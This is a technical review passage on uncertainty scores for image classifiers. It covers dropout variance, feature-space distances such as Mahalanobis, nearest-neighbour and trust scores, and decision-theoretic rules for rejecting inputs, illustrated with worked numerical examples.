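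Some evidence suggests that the spread across dropout passes can be useful even without the Bayesian argument. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied dropout only at prediction time, to networks trained without it, so the claim that training had fitted a posterior could not apply. The tasks were sharpening low-resolution images and estimating depth from a single photograph. The variance across passes tracked the errors about as well as ordinary MC dropout did, and sometimes better. Mi and colleagues justify the method with an inequality. If C is the error of the average prediction, the chance that a random pass misses the truth by at least t is at most the variance divided by (t − C)², for any t larger than C. This gives no protection when the average is badly wrong, because all passes can make similar errors. The experiments were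 also limited to regression. For classification, Mi and colleagues remark that plain entropy methods had already outperformed MC dropout.

The dropout rate affects the ranking of images. Different images depend on different units, so a higher rate may not multiply every image's spread by the same factor, which would preserve the order. It would make more sense to compare a few rates by their AURC or AUROC on validation images than to pick the rate with the highest accuracy, whose spread may not be informative.

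Flatness is potentially the most damaging problem, because a score that is equal for all inputs has an AUROC of 0.5. In classification, the softmax function may hide this problem by making the score vary between images even when the spread of the logits does not. Suppose the gap between two logits varies by plus or minus 2 across passes for every image. If an image's average gap is zero, the probability of the first class moves between 0.12 and 0.88, and the mutual information is about 0.33. If the average gap is 8, the probability moves between 0.998 and 0.99995, and the mutual information is below 0.001, because softmax compresses large gaps. The score would then rank the images in the same order as max response from a single pass, while requiring many times the computation. Monte Carlo dropout adds information only if the masks shift the logits more for some images than for others with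 the same average gap, and only a comparison on real images can show whether they do.

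## Scores computed from distances in feature space

An uncertainty score can also come from comparing an image's features with those of the training images. Training corrects the network's labels only on the training images, so if a new image's features are far from those of every training image, its label is an extrapolation. Ji and colleagues support this intuition with an upper bound on the error, and this bound rises as training images become sparser around the input.

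Distance scores usually take features from the layer just before the logits, but can use earlier layers. The distance can be Euclidean (straight-line) or can account for the spread of the training features. It can be measured to the centre of a class, to the centre of a cluster found without labels, or to individual training images. Some scores use the predicted class, while others use the nearest class. Because of these differences, two distance scores can rank the same images in opposite orders.

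### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a network has only two features, and the features of its cat images have a mean of (0, 0). Each feature has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so the cats form a narrow diagonal band. Image P has features (2, 2) and image Q has features (1, −1). Some cats are found near P, which lies along the band, but almost none are found near Q, which lies to one side of it. Euclidean distance still makes P look less reliable, because P is 2.83 from the mean and Q is only 1.41.

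Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the spread in that direction. For features f, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances of the features and how they vary together, its square is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For features (a, b) in this example, d² is (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19. This gives 4.2 for P and 20 for Q, which reverses the Euclidean ranking. Most scores use d² itself, since taking the square root would not change the order.

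In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) found a similar pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. They tried to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images using one direction of feature space at a time. The directions in which the training features varied most dominated the Euclidean distance but were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart.

### Class distance

The standard class distance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Its basic form has three steps:

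1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from each training image's features, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new image, compute d² to every class mean. The smallest value is the uncertainty score:

s = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues justify this by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. The logarithm of the density of class c is −d²/2 plus a constant. Multiplying out d² gives a term fᵀΣ⁻¹f, which is the same for every class, and a remainder that is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like a logit. Converting the densities into class probabilities cancels the shared term and leaves a softmax classifier. The shared term grows fastest as f moves away from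 all the classes, so class distance keeps information that softmax discards.

The argument shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but not that a softmax classifier has Gaussian classes. As further support, Lee and colleagues labelled test images by the nearest class mean and matched the softmax's accuracy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accepts this as evidence that the classes are Gaussian, but the evidence is weak because labelling by the nearest mean works for well-separated classes of any shape.

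The full method also changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, which Lee and colleagues found can separate familiar from novel images better. In addition, it computes the distance at several layers and adds the results, with weights fitted by logistic regression. They tested both changes on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers from the SVHN dataset as novel images. The AUROC was 0.899 for max response and 0.939 for class distance at the final features. The AUROC for class distance rose to 0.983 with the pixel change, 0.984 with several layers and 0.991 with both.

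Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on a validation set of 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same novel dataset as the test, so the method was tuned to the kind of novelty it was tested on. They also replaced the novel images with adversarial ones, which are familiar images altered to mislead the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.984 to 0.844, still above the 0.795 for max response. Later work mostly uses the final features alone, so a "Mahalanobis" score may refer to quite different methods in different papers.

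### Cluster distance

A distance score does not need class labels. The k-means algorithm can divide the training features into clusters by assigning each image to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its images, and repeating until the assignments stop changing. Cluster distance is then the distance from a new image's features to the nearest cluster. Using clusters could help if one class has several distinct forms, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, whose average lies where there are few images of either.

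Ji and colleagues credit this score to *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), but that paper uses a different one. Its score is the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the new image's features and those of the most similar training image, multiplied by the norm (length) of the new image's features. *CSI* uses k-means only to save memory and computation, by replacing the training images with cluster centres. In tests where a single CIFAR-10 class was familiar, using 1% as many centres as training images gave an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.943 for the full training set.

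Tack and colleagues also trained their networks differently, using contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. Rotated copies count as different images. A result for cluster distance on an ordinary classifier therefore can't be treated as a result for CSI.

Sehwag and colleagues proposed scoring an image by its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster of training features. They found the clusters by running k-means on the features of a contrastively trained network, and gave each cluster its own covariance matrix. Using more clusters helped in the first three blocks of the network. One cluster worked better than several in the last block, which gave the best results overall, so their main experiments used the distance to a single centre for the whole training set.

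### Nearest-neighbour distance

A class mean or cluster centre summarizes many images, and the summary may be poor if they form an irregular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), by Sun and colleagues, instead uses the training images themselves:

1. Divide each training image's features by their norm, so that every feature vector has length 1.
2. Do the same for the new image, giving z.
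3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every training vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the uncertainty score.

With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image could make a new image look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk but makes the score less sensitive to small groups of training images. The score also gives an estimate of density that doesn't assume Gaussian features. If the k nearest of n training vectors lie within a radius r_k, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of that radius, so ranking images from smallest to largest r_k ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density.

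Storing the features of every training image takes a lot of memory. With 50,000 images and 512 features per image, the software must store 25.6 million numbers, more than twice the number of weights in the ResNet-18 described earlier. Class distance with ten classes needs about 267,000 numbers, nearly all of them in the covariance matrix.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes r_k for every training image and sets the threshold at the value that only a chosen fraction, say 5%, exceed. Since the network was fitted to these images, new images of the same kind may have somewhat larger r_k, and the rule may reject more than 5% of them. Setting the threshold on labelled validation images avoids this problem.

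### The trust score

Class distance ignores the network's label. If the network calls an image a dog but its features lie at the centre of the cats, class distance is low even though the label is probably wrong. The trust score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) by Jiang and colleagues, takes the label into account. It first removes the training images of each class that lie in its sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. It then computes

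trust = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

Each distance is to the nearest remaining training image of the class, although Jiang and colleagues also allow the distance to the k nearest images or to the class centre. A higher value means a more reliable label. A value below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

Like margin, the trust score compares the leading class with its closest alternative, so it suits ambiguous images better than novel ones. In the two-feature example, add a dog class with mean (4, 4) and the same covariance as the cats, and suppose the network labels both P and Q as cats. P lies exactly halfway between the class centres, so its trust score is 1. Q is 1.41 from the cat centre and 5.83 from the dog centre in Euclidean distance, so its trust score is 4.1. Q therefore ranks as more reliable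 than P by trust score, but as much less reliable by class distance (20 against 4.2). The trust score also stays the same if both distances grow tenfold, so an image far from every class can get the same score as a typical one.

### An early neighbour-based score

An earlier attempt to replace softmax scores with distances is now mainly of historical interest. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, find the k nearest training images by Euclidean distance between features, and give nearer ones more weight. If d_j is the distance to neighbour j, the confidence score is

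D = (sum of exp(−d_j) over neighbours that share the predicted label) / (sum of exp(−d_j) over all k neighbours)

If an image labelled "cat" has three neighbours, two cats at distances 1 and 2 and a dog at distance 2, then D is 0.79. Adding 10 to all three distances leaves D unchanged, because the factor exp(−10) cancels. D therefore measures how much the neighbours agree with the label, although Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe it as an estimate of local density. It can flag a novel image only if the neighbours have mixed labels.

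They found that the score needed suitable features and tried two ways of getting them through training. One adds a distance loss to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + 0.2 × average distance loss over sampled pairs of images

For two images of the same class, the distance loss is the distance between their features, so training pulls the features together. For two images of different classes, the loss is max(0, 25 − distance), which pushes the features apart until they are 25 apart. The alternative is adversarial training, which adds a copy of each image with its pixels shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the classification loss. Mandelbaum and Weinshall had not expected this to help the distances, and suggest that it separates neighbouring images with different labels. Using both methods together gave worse results.

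They compared D with entropy and with "max margin", their name for max response. For Monte Carlo dropout, they averaged the outputs of 100 passes and computed the same scores from the average. They used the datasets CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes). The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong from correct labels.

| Score | Training or method | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
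|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | ordinary | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.904 |
| Entropy | ordinary | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.916 |
| Neighbour score D | ordinary | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.916 |
| Max response | MC dropout | 0.836 | 0.804 | not tested |
| Entropy | MC dropout | 0.833 | 0.810 | not tested |
| Neighbour score D | MC dropout | 0.726 | 0.671 | not tested |
| Entropy | distance loss | 0.837 | 0.786 | 0.907 |
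| Neighbour score D | distance loss | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.925 |
| Entropy | adversarial | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.918 |
| Neighbour score D | adversarial | 0.843 | 0.863 | 0.925 |

On ordinary networks, D did worse than entropy on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 and tied with it on SVHN. It did better than entropy only after special training, and its best result on CIFAR-100 was only 0.002 above the best entropy result. The gain on STL-10 was much larger. Mandelbaum and Weinshall conclude that their score beats MC dropout, but they compare D on specially trained networks with dropout on ordinary ones. Without the special training, MC dropout with either softmax score did better than D.

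Their tests on novel images used STL-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the novel one, then the reverse. On ordinary networks, D again came last, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.810 for entropy in the STL-10 test and 0.904 against 0.917 in the SVHN test. Adversarial training raised D to 0.901 and 0.996, but it also raised entropy to 0.870 and 0.992, so most of the improvement came from the training. House numbers look very different from animals, so this novelty is easy to detect. The comparison did not include MC dropout.

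Another experiment labeled images with a pair of networks, one trained with the distance loss and one ordinary. The pair's labels were judged by distances in the first network's feature space. This gave an AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.844 for entropy on a pair of ordinary networks. The features used to judge a label evidently don't have to come only from the network that produced it, although training a second network gives up the advantage of a post-hoc score.

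Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, later tested the score without any retraining on a classifier of German traffic signs that was 99.27% accurate. The score separated errors from correct labels slightly less well than the variance over 100 dropout passes did. The test set contained only about a hundred errors, so this small difference may be due to chance. The 2017 networks were 60% accurate on CIFAR-100, which is weak by later standards, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current classifiers.

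### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps visibly different images to nearly the same features, as with the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. No distance metric can then separate those images.

Ji and colleagues had a related problem with a score that groups images by the transformation applied to them, such as rotation. They could not get it to work on their classifiers, apparently because transforming an image barely changed its features.

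Neural collapse is a related effect within the known classes. Late in training, the features of each class contract around their mean and the class means spread out at equal angles, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) describe in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. With ten classes, the cosine between any two centred means approaches −1/9. This may help a distance score if novel images land outside the tight clusters, but it harms the score if they land inside. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned largely determine which scores work.

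Measuring distances at earlier layers partly solves this problem, because those layers retain details that the final features have lost. Lee and colleagues found that these distances were often better at detecting novel images than distances at the final features. Changing the training can also help. Sehwag and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as novel, and got an AUROC of 0.553 after training with labels and 0.696 after contrastive training without them. But contrastive training did worse on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be difficult for networks trained on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.452 compared with 0.755 for training with labels.

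### Covariances that are hard to estimate

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a matrix estimated separately for each class would have zero variance in at least 13 directions, and Σ⁻¹ would not exist. This is a practical reason for sharing one matrix among the classes. Even an invertible matrix may be unreliable, because Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions with little spread. If the true variance in some direction is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, that direction contributes twice as much to d² as it should. Neural collapse makes this problem worse by shrinking the spread within each class.

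One repair is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, typically a multiple of the identity matrix, so that no variance is close to zero. Sehwag and colleagues used it in a detector that receives five images of each novel class in advance and compares an input's distance to the familiar images with its distance to the novel ones. They credit shrinkage with raising the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.771 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. However, they also report 0.696 without any novel images, so some of the gain may come from having the examples.

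Sharing one matrix also has a drawback when there are many classes, because it averages spreads that may be very different. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite reports of numerical problems with Mahalanobis distance at 1,000 classes. These problems are not inevitable, since Müller and Hein (2025) computed the distance for 44 networks trained on ImageNet in *Mahalanobis++*. It worked very well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy, so they examined the norms of the features.

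### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

In a SwinV2-B network that Müller and Hein studied, the norms of feature vectors varied far more, both within classes and between them, than they would if the features of each class were Gaussian. Gaussian features would give nearly equal norms within a class, because the squared norm is a sum over many features (1,024 in this network) and random deviations in such a sum largely cancel. The norms would cluster around √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the feature variances and ‖μ‖ is the norm of the class mean.

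An example shows how this distorts the distances. Suppose class A has features of norm 2 that spread sideways, at right angles to the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Class B has features of norm 10 and a sideways standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally large, the shared standard deviation is √((0.04 + 1)/2), or 0.72. An ordinary image of class B that lies 2 units to the side of B's mean is then 2.8 shared standard deviations away. A novel image that lies 1 unit to the side of A's mean is five of A's own standard deviations away but only 1.4 shared ones, so it scores as more familiar than the ordinary image.

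Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, images with small feature norms had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, so the score accepted many novel images. This also explains the earlier finding that Mahalanobis distance can fail on plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network weakly and get small norms.

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. In the example, both classes then have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1. The ordinary image is 2.0 standard deviations from its class mean and the novel one about 4.5, so the novel image is correctly ranked as farther away. Normalization also brought the real features closer to the assumption of a shared covariance. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how much the class variances differ from the shared ones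 fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

Müller and Hein tested the repair by setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed and counting the share of novel images that also passed. The repair lowered that share from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over the 44 networks and five sets of novel images. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a set whose makers had removed images of familiar classes, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images on each of three networks, counting a test as failed if at least 10% of the images passed. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three networks, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

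The repair made three of the 44 networks worse: a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg. The transformers' norms were already roughly consistent with the Gaussian assumption. For the larger transformer, the share of novel images that passed rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

Normalization also improved an older fix, relative Mahalanobis distance. This score fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it from the class distance. The subtraction gives less weight to directions in which an image is unusual for every class, which is meant to help detect novel classes that resemble the training classes. Normalization reduced the average share of novel images that passed from 41.8% to 38.9%, but Mahalanobis++ was still better.

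Whether to divide by the norm depends on how the network was trained. Contrastive training tends to give familiar images larger norms, so Tack and colleagues multiplied by the norm to use that signal. Müller and Hein tested only the separation of novel from familiar images, so their results do not establish that Mahalanobis++ catches wrong labels on familiar classes.

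## Theory: which inputs ought to be rejected

Max response and feature distance can rank the same images in opposite orders. Decision theory would determine which order is right if the true probabilities were known. When every input belongs to a familiar class, the right order comes from ranking inputs by max response, computed from the true probabilities. When some inputs belong to novel classes, the best rule also depends on how common an input is among novel images relative to familiar ones. Estimating this from training data that contains only familiar classes requires further assumptions.

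### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed amount c, such as the price of a specialist's time. Let q_k be the true probability that an image belongs to class k, and q_max the largest of these probabilities. Releasing label k has an expected cost of 1 − q_k, which is lowest for the most probable class. Abstaining costs c. It is therefore cheaper to abstain when

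1 − q_max > c

and to release the most probable label otherwise. The average cost of the system is the average of the costs for single images, so making the cheapest choice for each image also gives the lowest average. This is Chow's rule. At c = 0.2 it rejects every image whose largest probability is below 0.8. With ten classes q_max is never below 0.1, so abstaining never pays if it costs more than 0.9.

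A user who fixes the coverage instead of the cost should also reject the images with the lowest q_max. If the system releases one image and rejects another with a higher q_max, swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the same result from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. The best score under the lemma is a likelihood ratio, the frequency of an input among correctly labelled inputs divided by its frequency among wrongly labelled ones. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is a constant times q_max / (1 − q_max), so it ranks images in the same order as q_max.

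The rule changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose calling a malignant mole benign has a loss of 10 and the opposite error has a loss of 1. If a mole is benign with probability 0.95, labeling it "benign" has an expected loss of 0.5. If a mole is malignant with probability 0.95, labeling it "malignant" has an expected loss of only 0.05, although q_max is the same. The rule should therefore compare c with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the released label and equals 1 − q_max when every error has a loss of 1.

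### Margin and entropy under Chow's rule

With two classes, margin and entropy rank images as max response does, so they are optimal too. With three or more classes they are not, even when they use the true probabilities:

| Image | True probabilities | Chance of error | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
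| 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

A system that may release two of the three labels should release those of images 1 and 2. Ranking by margin would instead release those of images 1 and 3, because the top two classes for image 2 have similar probabilities. If the system may release only one label, it should release that of image 1, but ranking by entropy would release that of image 2, whose probability is spread over fewer classes. In general, no threshold on margin or entropy can reproduce Chow's rule.

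Heng and Soh prove that the logit margin is optimal if the softmax probabilities are right and the classes below the top two have negligible probability. In that case 1 − p₁ is nearly p₂, so the logit margin, ln(p₁/p₂), is nearly the log odds that the label is correct. A common fault is that a network's logits are all too large by the same factor, which makes its probabilities too extreme. Max response may then rank images differently than it should, but the order by logit margin stays the same because every margin is multiplied by that factor.

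All these results concern the true probabilities, whereas a classifier supplies softmax probabilities. Comparing 1 − p₁ with c requires the softmax probabilities to equal the true ones. Ranking requires only that p₁ put images in the same order as their true chance of being labelled correctly. Calibration does not guarantee this order, as with the share-price models. Heng and Soh's theorem assumes a stronger condition, that the largest softmax probability equals the true probability at every input. Real networks do not meet this condition, so margin or entropy may catch more errors than max response on a particular network.

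### Streams that mix familiar and novel classes

Chow's rule assumes that one of the known classes is correct. Suppose instead that a share π of the inputs comes from novel classes. Write p_in for the density of familiar inputs at a given point, meaning how concentrated they are there, and p_out for the density of novel ones. If the input is familiar, the label is wrong with probability r = 1 − q_max. If the input is novel, the label is certainly wrong. Weighting these cases by how often each source produces such an input gives the expected error:

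[(1 − π) p_in r + π p_out] / [(1 − π) p_in + π p_out]

Abstaining is cheaper when this exceeds c. Multiplying out and dividing by (1 − π) p_in turns the condition into

r + (1 − c) × π/(1 − π) × p_out/p_in > c

The rule depends on the density ratio p_out/p_in as well as max response. Suppose 10% of the stream is novel, c is 0.2, and two images have a largest probability of 0.95. If the first is a tenth as common among novel inputs as among familiar ones, its expected error is 6% and the system should release the label. If the second is five times as common among novel inputs as among familiar ones, its expected error is 39% and the system should abstain. Max response gives both images the same score, so no threshold on it can separate them.

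In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of this form with separate penalties for rejecting a familiar input and for labelling a novel one. It reduces to Chow's rule when the penalty for labelling novel inputs is zero. If errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, the rule depends only on the density ratio, and the task is pure novelty detection.

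The share of novel inputs is rarely known and may change over time. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid it by stating the goal differently. Their system must release at least a share t of familiar inputs. Subject to that, it minimizes (1 − α) times the selective risk on familiar inputs plus α times the share of novel inputs released, where α expresses how much the user cares about novelty. The optimal score is

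s = r + [α t / (1 − α)] × p_out/p_in

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, for example, the score is r plus 0.9 times the density ratio. The result holds for any classifier, even a poor one, as long as r is its true conditional risk. On a plot of r against the density ratio, a straight line separates the inputs to release from those to reject. Franc and colleagues conclude that thresholding only max response or only a novelty score is suboptimal for this task. An earlier method that combines two scores through a product works well in practice, but it is also suboptimal if both scores are ideal.

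Narasimhan and colleagues also show how badly max response can fail on novel classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may also be given images of foxes. Suppose one image is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and another is a fox with probability 0.90, a cat with probability 0.09 and a dog with probability 0.01. Even a perfect classifier learns only the relative odds of cat and dog, so it gives the first image 0.5 for each class and the second 0.9 for "cat". Max response therefore ranks the second image as far more reliable, although its label is wrong 91% of the time, compared with 50% for the first.

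For this setting, Narasimhan and colleagues describe the optimal rule as the opposite of max response, since it rejects an image when the largest probability is above a threshold. However, the threshold for each image depends on the chance that the image belongs to the missing class, so the result does not justify rejecting confident predictions in general.

### Distance as a stand-in for the density ratio

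The mixed-stream rule gives a formal reason to add a distance to a softmax score, but a distance can estimate only p_in. Computing the ratio p_out/p_in also requires an assumption about p_out. The simplest is that novel inputs are spread evenly over feature space, which makes the ratio a constant divided by p_in. If the familiar classes are Gaussian, the ratio near a class is proportional to exp(d²/2), where d is the distance to that class, so class distance ranks inputs correctly for novelty.

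The exponential affects how a rule should combine distance with max response. Images P and Q from the earlier two-feature example have squared distances of 4.2 and 20, so under this assumption their density ratios differ by a factor of about 2,700. Because the ratio rises so steeply, the optimal rule is close to applying separate thresholds to max response and distance. Adding d² to 1 − p₁ would give a different rule.

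Relative Mahalanobis distance fits the same scheme but assumes instead that novel inputs follow one broad Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. Both assumptions fail for a novel class whose features lie among those of a familiar class, as the dogs' features did among the cats'. In that region p_in is high, but p_out may be higher.

Heng and Soh use distances to estimate a different ratio. They divide the training images into those the network labels correctly and those it labels wrongly, then subtract a new image's distance to one group from its distance to the other. This is optimal if both groups have Gaussian features. But networks often label nearly all their training images correctly, which leaves few examples in the second group and none from a novel class.

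Franc and colleagues use unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in operation. They train a second classifier to tell these recordings from the training images, and use it to estimate how much more common an input is in the recordings than in the training data. If an input is 1.4 times as common in the recordings, and 10% of the recordings are novel, its density ratio is (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5. The method replaces the guess about p_out with data, but someone must collect the recordings and estimate the novel share, and later novel inputs must resemble the recorded ones.

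### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the usual kind of network becomes more confident, rather than less, far from anything it was trained on. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own such function.

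Multiplying an input by an ever larger number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. If the logit for "cat" grows by 0.3 for each unit of α and the logit for "dog" by 0.2, then, ignoring the constants, the gap is 1 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 100. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.73 to 0.99995, and it approaches 1 as α grows. The proof covers almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

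Margin and entropy fail along with max response, since they also approach their values for complete certainty. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by 10 only means that α must be ten times as large to give the same confidence. The proof does not extend directly to MC dropout. Each pass is a ReLU network whose max response approaches 1, but if different masks favour different classes, the highest average probability stays below 1. Class distance should do better, because the features are also linear in α when α is large, so the squared distance grows roughly with α² unless the features stop changing.

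Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training images. Far from those images, all the logits are nearly zero, so every class gets about the same probability. Overconfidence far from the data therefore comes from the ReLU design rather than from classification in general.

The theorem is less applicable to photographs than the paper's title suggests, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by 100 does not produce a valid image. A picture of a novel class has pixel values in the same range as the training images, so it need not be far from them in the theorem's sense. The theorem removes a reason to expect low confidence on unfamiliar images, but it does not establish how confident a network will be on any particular novel class.

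### Learning to detect novelty from familiar images

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any method can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar ones. They count a method as successful if, as training data increases, the detector's expected error approaches the best achievable error at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and novel sources under consideration. They prove that no method can succeed if the combinations are unrestricted.

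Suppose familiar and novel inputs overlap in a region of the input space that holds 20% of the familiar inputs and 50% of the novel ones, and nothing distinguishes them there. If 5% of the stream is novel, rejecting the region causes errors on 19% of the stream and accepting it causes errors on 2.5%, so the detector should accept. If 60% of the stream is novel, rejecting causes errors on 8% and accepting on 30%, so it should reject. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

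AUROC does not depend on the share of novel inputs, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar impossibility result for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, because the best ranking can depend on which novel source appears. Even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a guarantee that holds as the training set grows without limit has little bearing on a training set of 50,000.

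Proofs that detection can be learned require assumptions about where novel inputs can be. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that lack of overlap is not enough, even for methods that may use any detector and have no limit set in advance on how much data they need. But detection becomes learnable if every novel input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The method accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training image and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, the required amount of data has a fixed limit. The paper proves similar results when the sources do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

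A rule that accepts inputs within τ of a training image uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a fixed threshold. The theory therefore supports distance scores for far novel classes, if the network's features separate those classes from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Franc and colleagues extend the impossibility result to systems that must detect both misclassified inputs from familiar classes and inputs from novel ones. No method that learns only from familiar data can come arbitrarily close to the optimal rule for every possible pair of familiar and novel data sources. A score's results on a benchmark of novel classes therefore depend partly on how well the score's implicit assumptions match the classes in that benchmark.

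### An error bound based on local density

Ji and colleagues use the linear regions of a ReLU network. They write each region as a pattern of ones and zeros, with one digit for each unit, where 1 means the unit is active. They then ask how often the network is wrong in the region that contains a new image.

Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in a region with N_i training images is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(2/δ) / (2N_i)). But a deep network has so many regions that new images almost always fall in regions with no training images, where this bound is infinite.

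Ji and colleagues therefore let nearby regions share their data. The weight between two regions is exp(−h²/(2ρ²)), where h is the number of units whose state differs and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. The local density P_i is the weighted number of training images around region i, scaled so that the densities of all regions add up to 1. In a small example with three units and ρ = 1, 90 training images have the pattern 110 and 10 have 011. Regions 111 and 001 are both empty. Region 111 differs from each occupied region by one unit and has a density of 0.19. Region 001 is one unit away from the smaller group but three away from the larger, so its density is only 0.02.

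The same weights give each region a smoothed error, to which nearby training errors contribute most. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected smoothed error ≤ observed smoothed error + (1/P_i) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

where N is the size of the whole training set. In the small example, the penalty is almost nine times as large for region 001 as for region 111. An image thus gets a high uncertainty score if the network makes errors on similar training images or if there are few such images.

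The bound is too loose to certify anything. Ji and colleagues trained on 42,500 images and usually selected δ = 0.001, which makes the square root 0.0095. At a local density of 0.001 the penalty is about 9.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The penalty is below 1 only where the density exceeds 0.0095. Because the densities add up to 1, at most 105 regions can meet that condition, whereas a layer of 512 units has about 10^154 possible patterns. Ji and colleagues use the logarithm of the bound because its values are so large.

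A loose bound can still rank images. Where the penalty is much larger than the smoothed error, local density almost entirely determines the ranking, and δ hardly affects it because δ scales every penalty equally. In those regions the score behaves like a distance score that compares patterns of active units instead of feature values. Ji and colleagues choose ρ and δ by how well the bound separates correct from wrong labels on validation images, so they treat δ as a setting to tune rather than a chosen level of risk.

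The theorem falls short of a guarantee about real errors in other ways. It bounds the smoothed error, which can differ from the region's own error however much data there is. It also treats the network as fixed before the data arrive, but the errors are counted on the network's training images, so the counts are likely to be too low. In practice, Ji and colleagues use only the units of the last ReLU layer and count all combinations of active units, including impossible ones.

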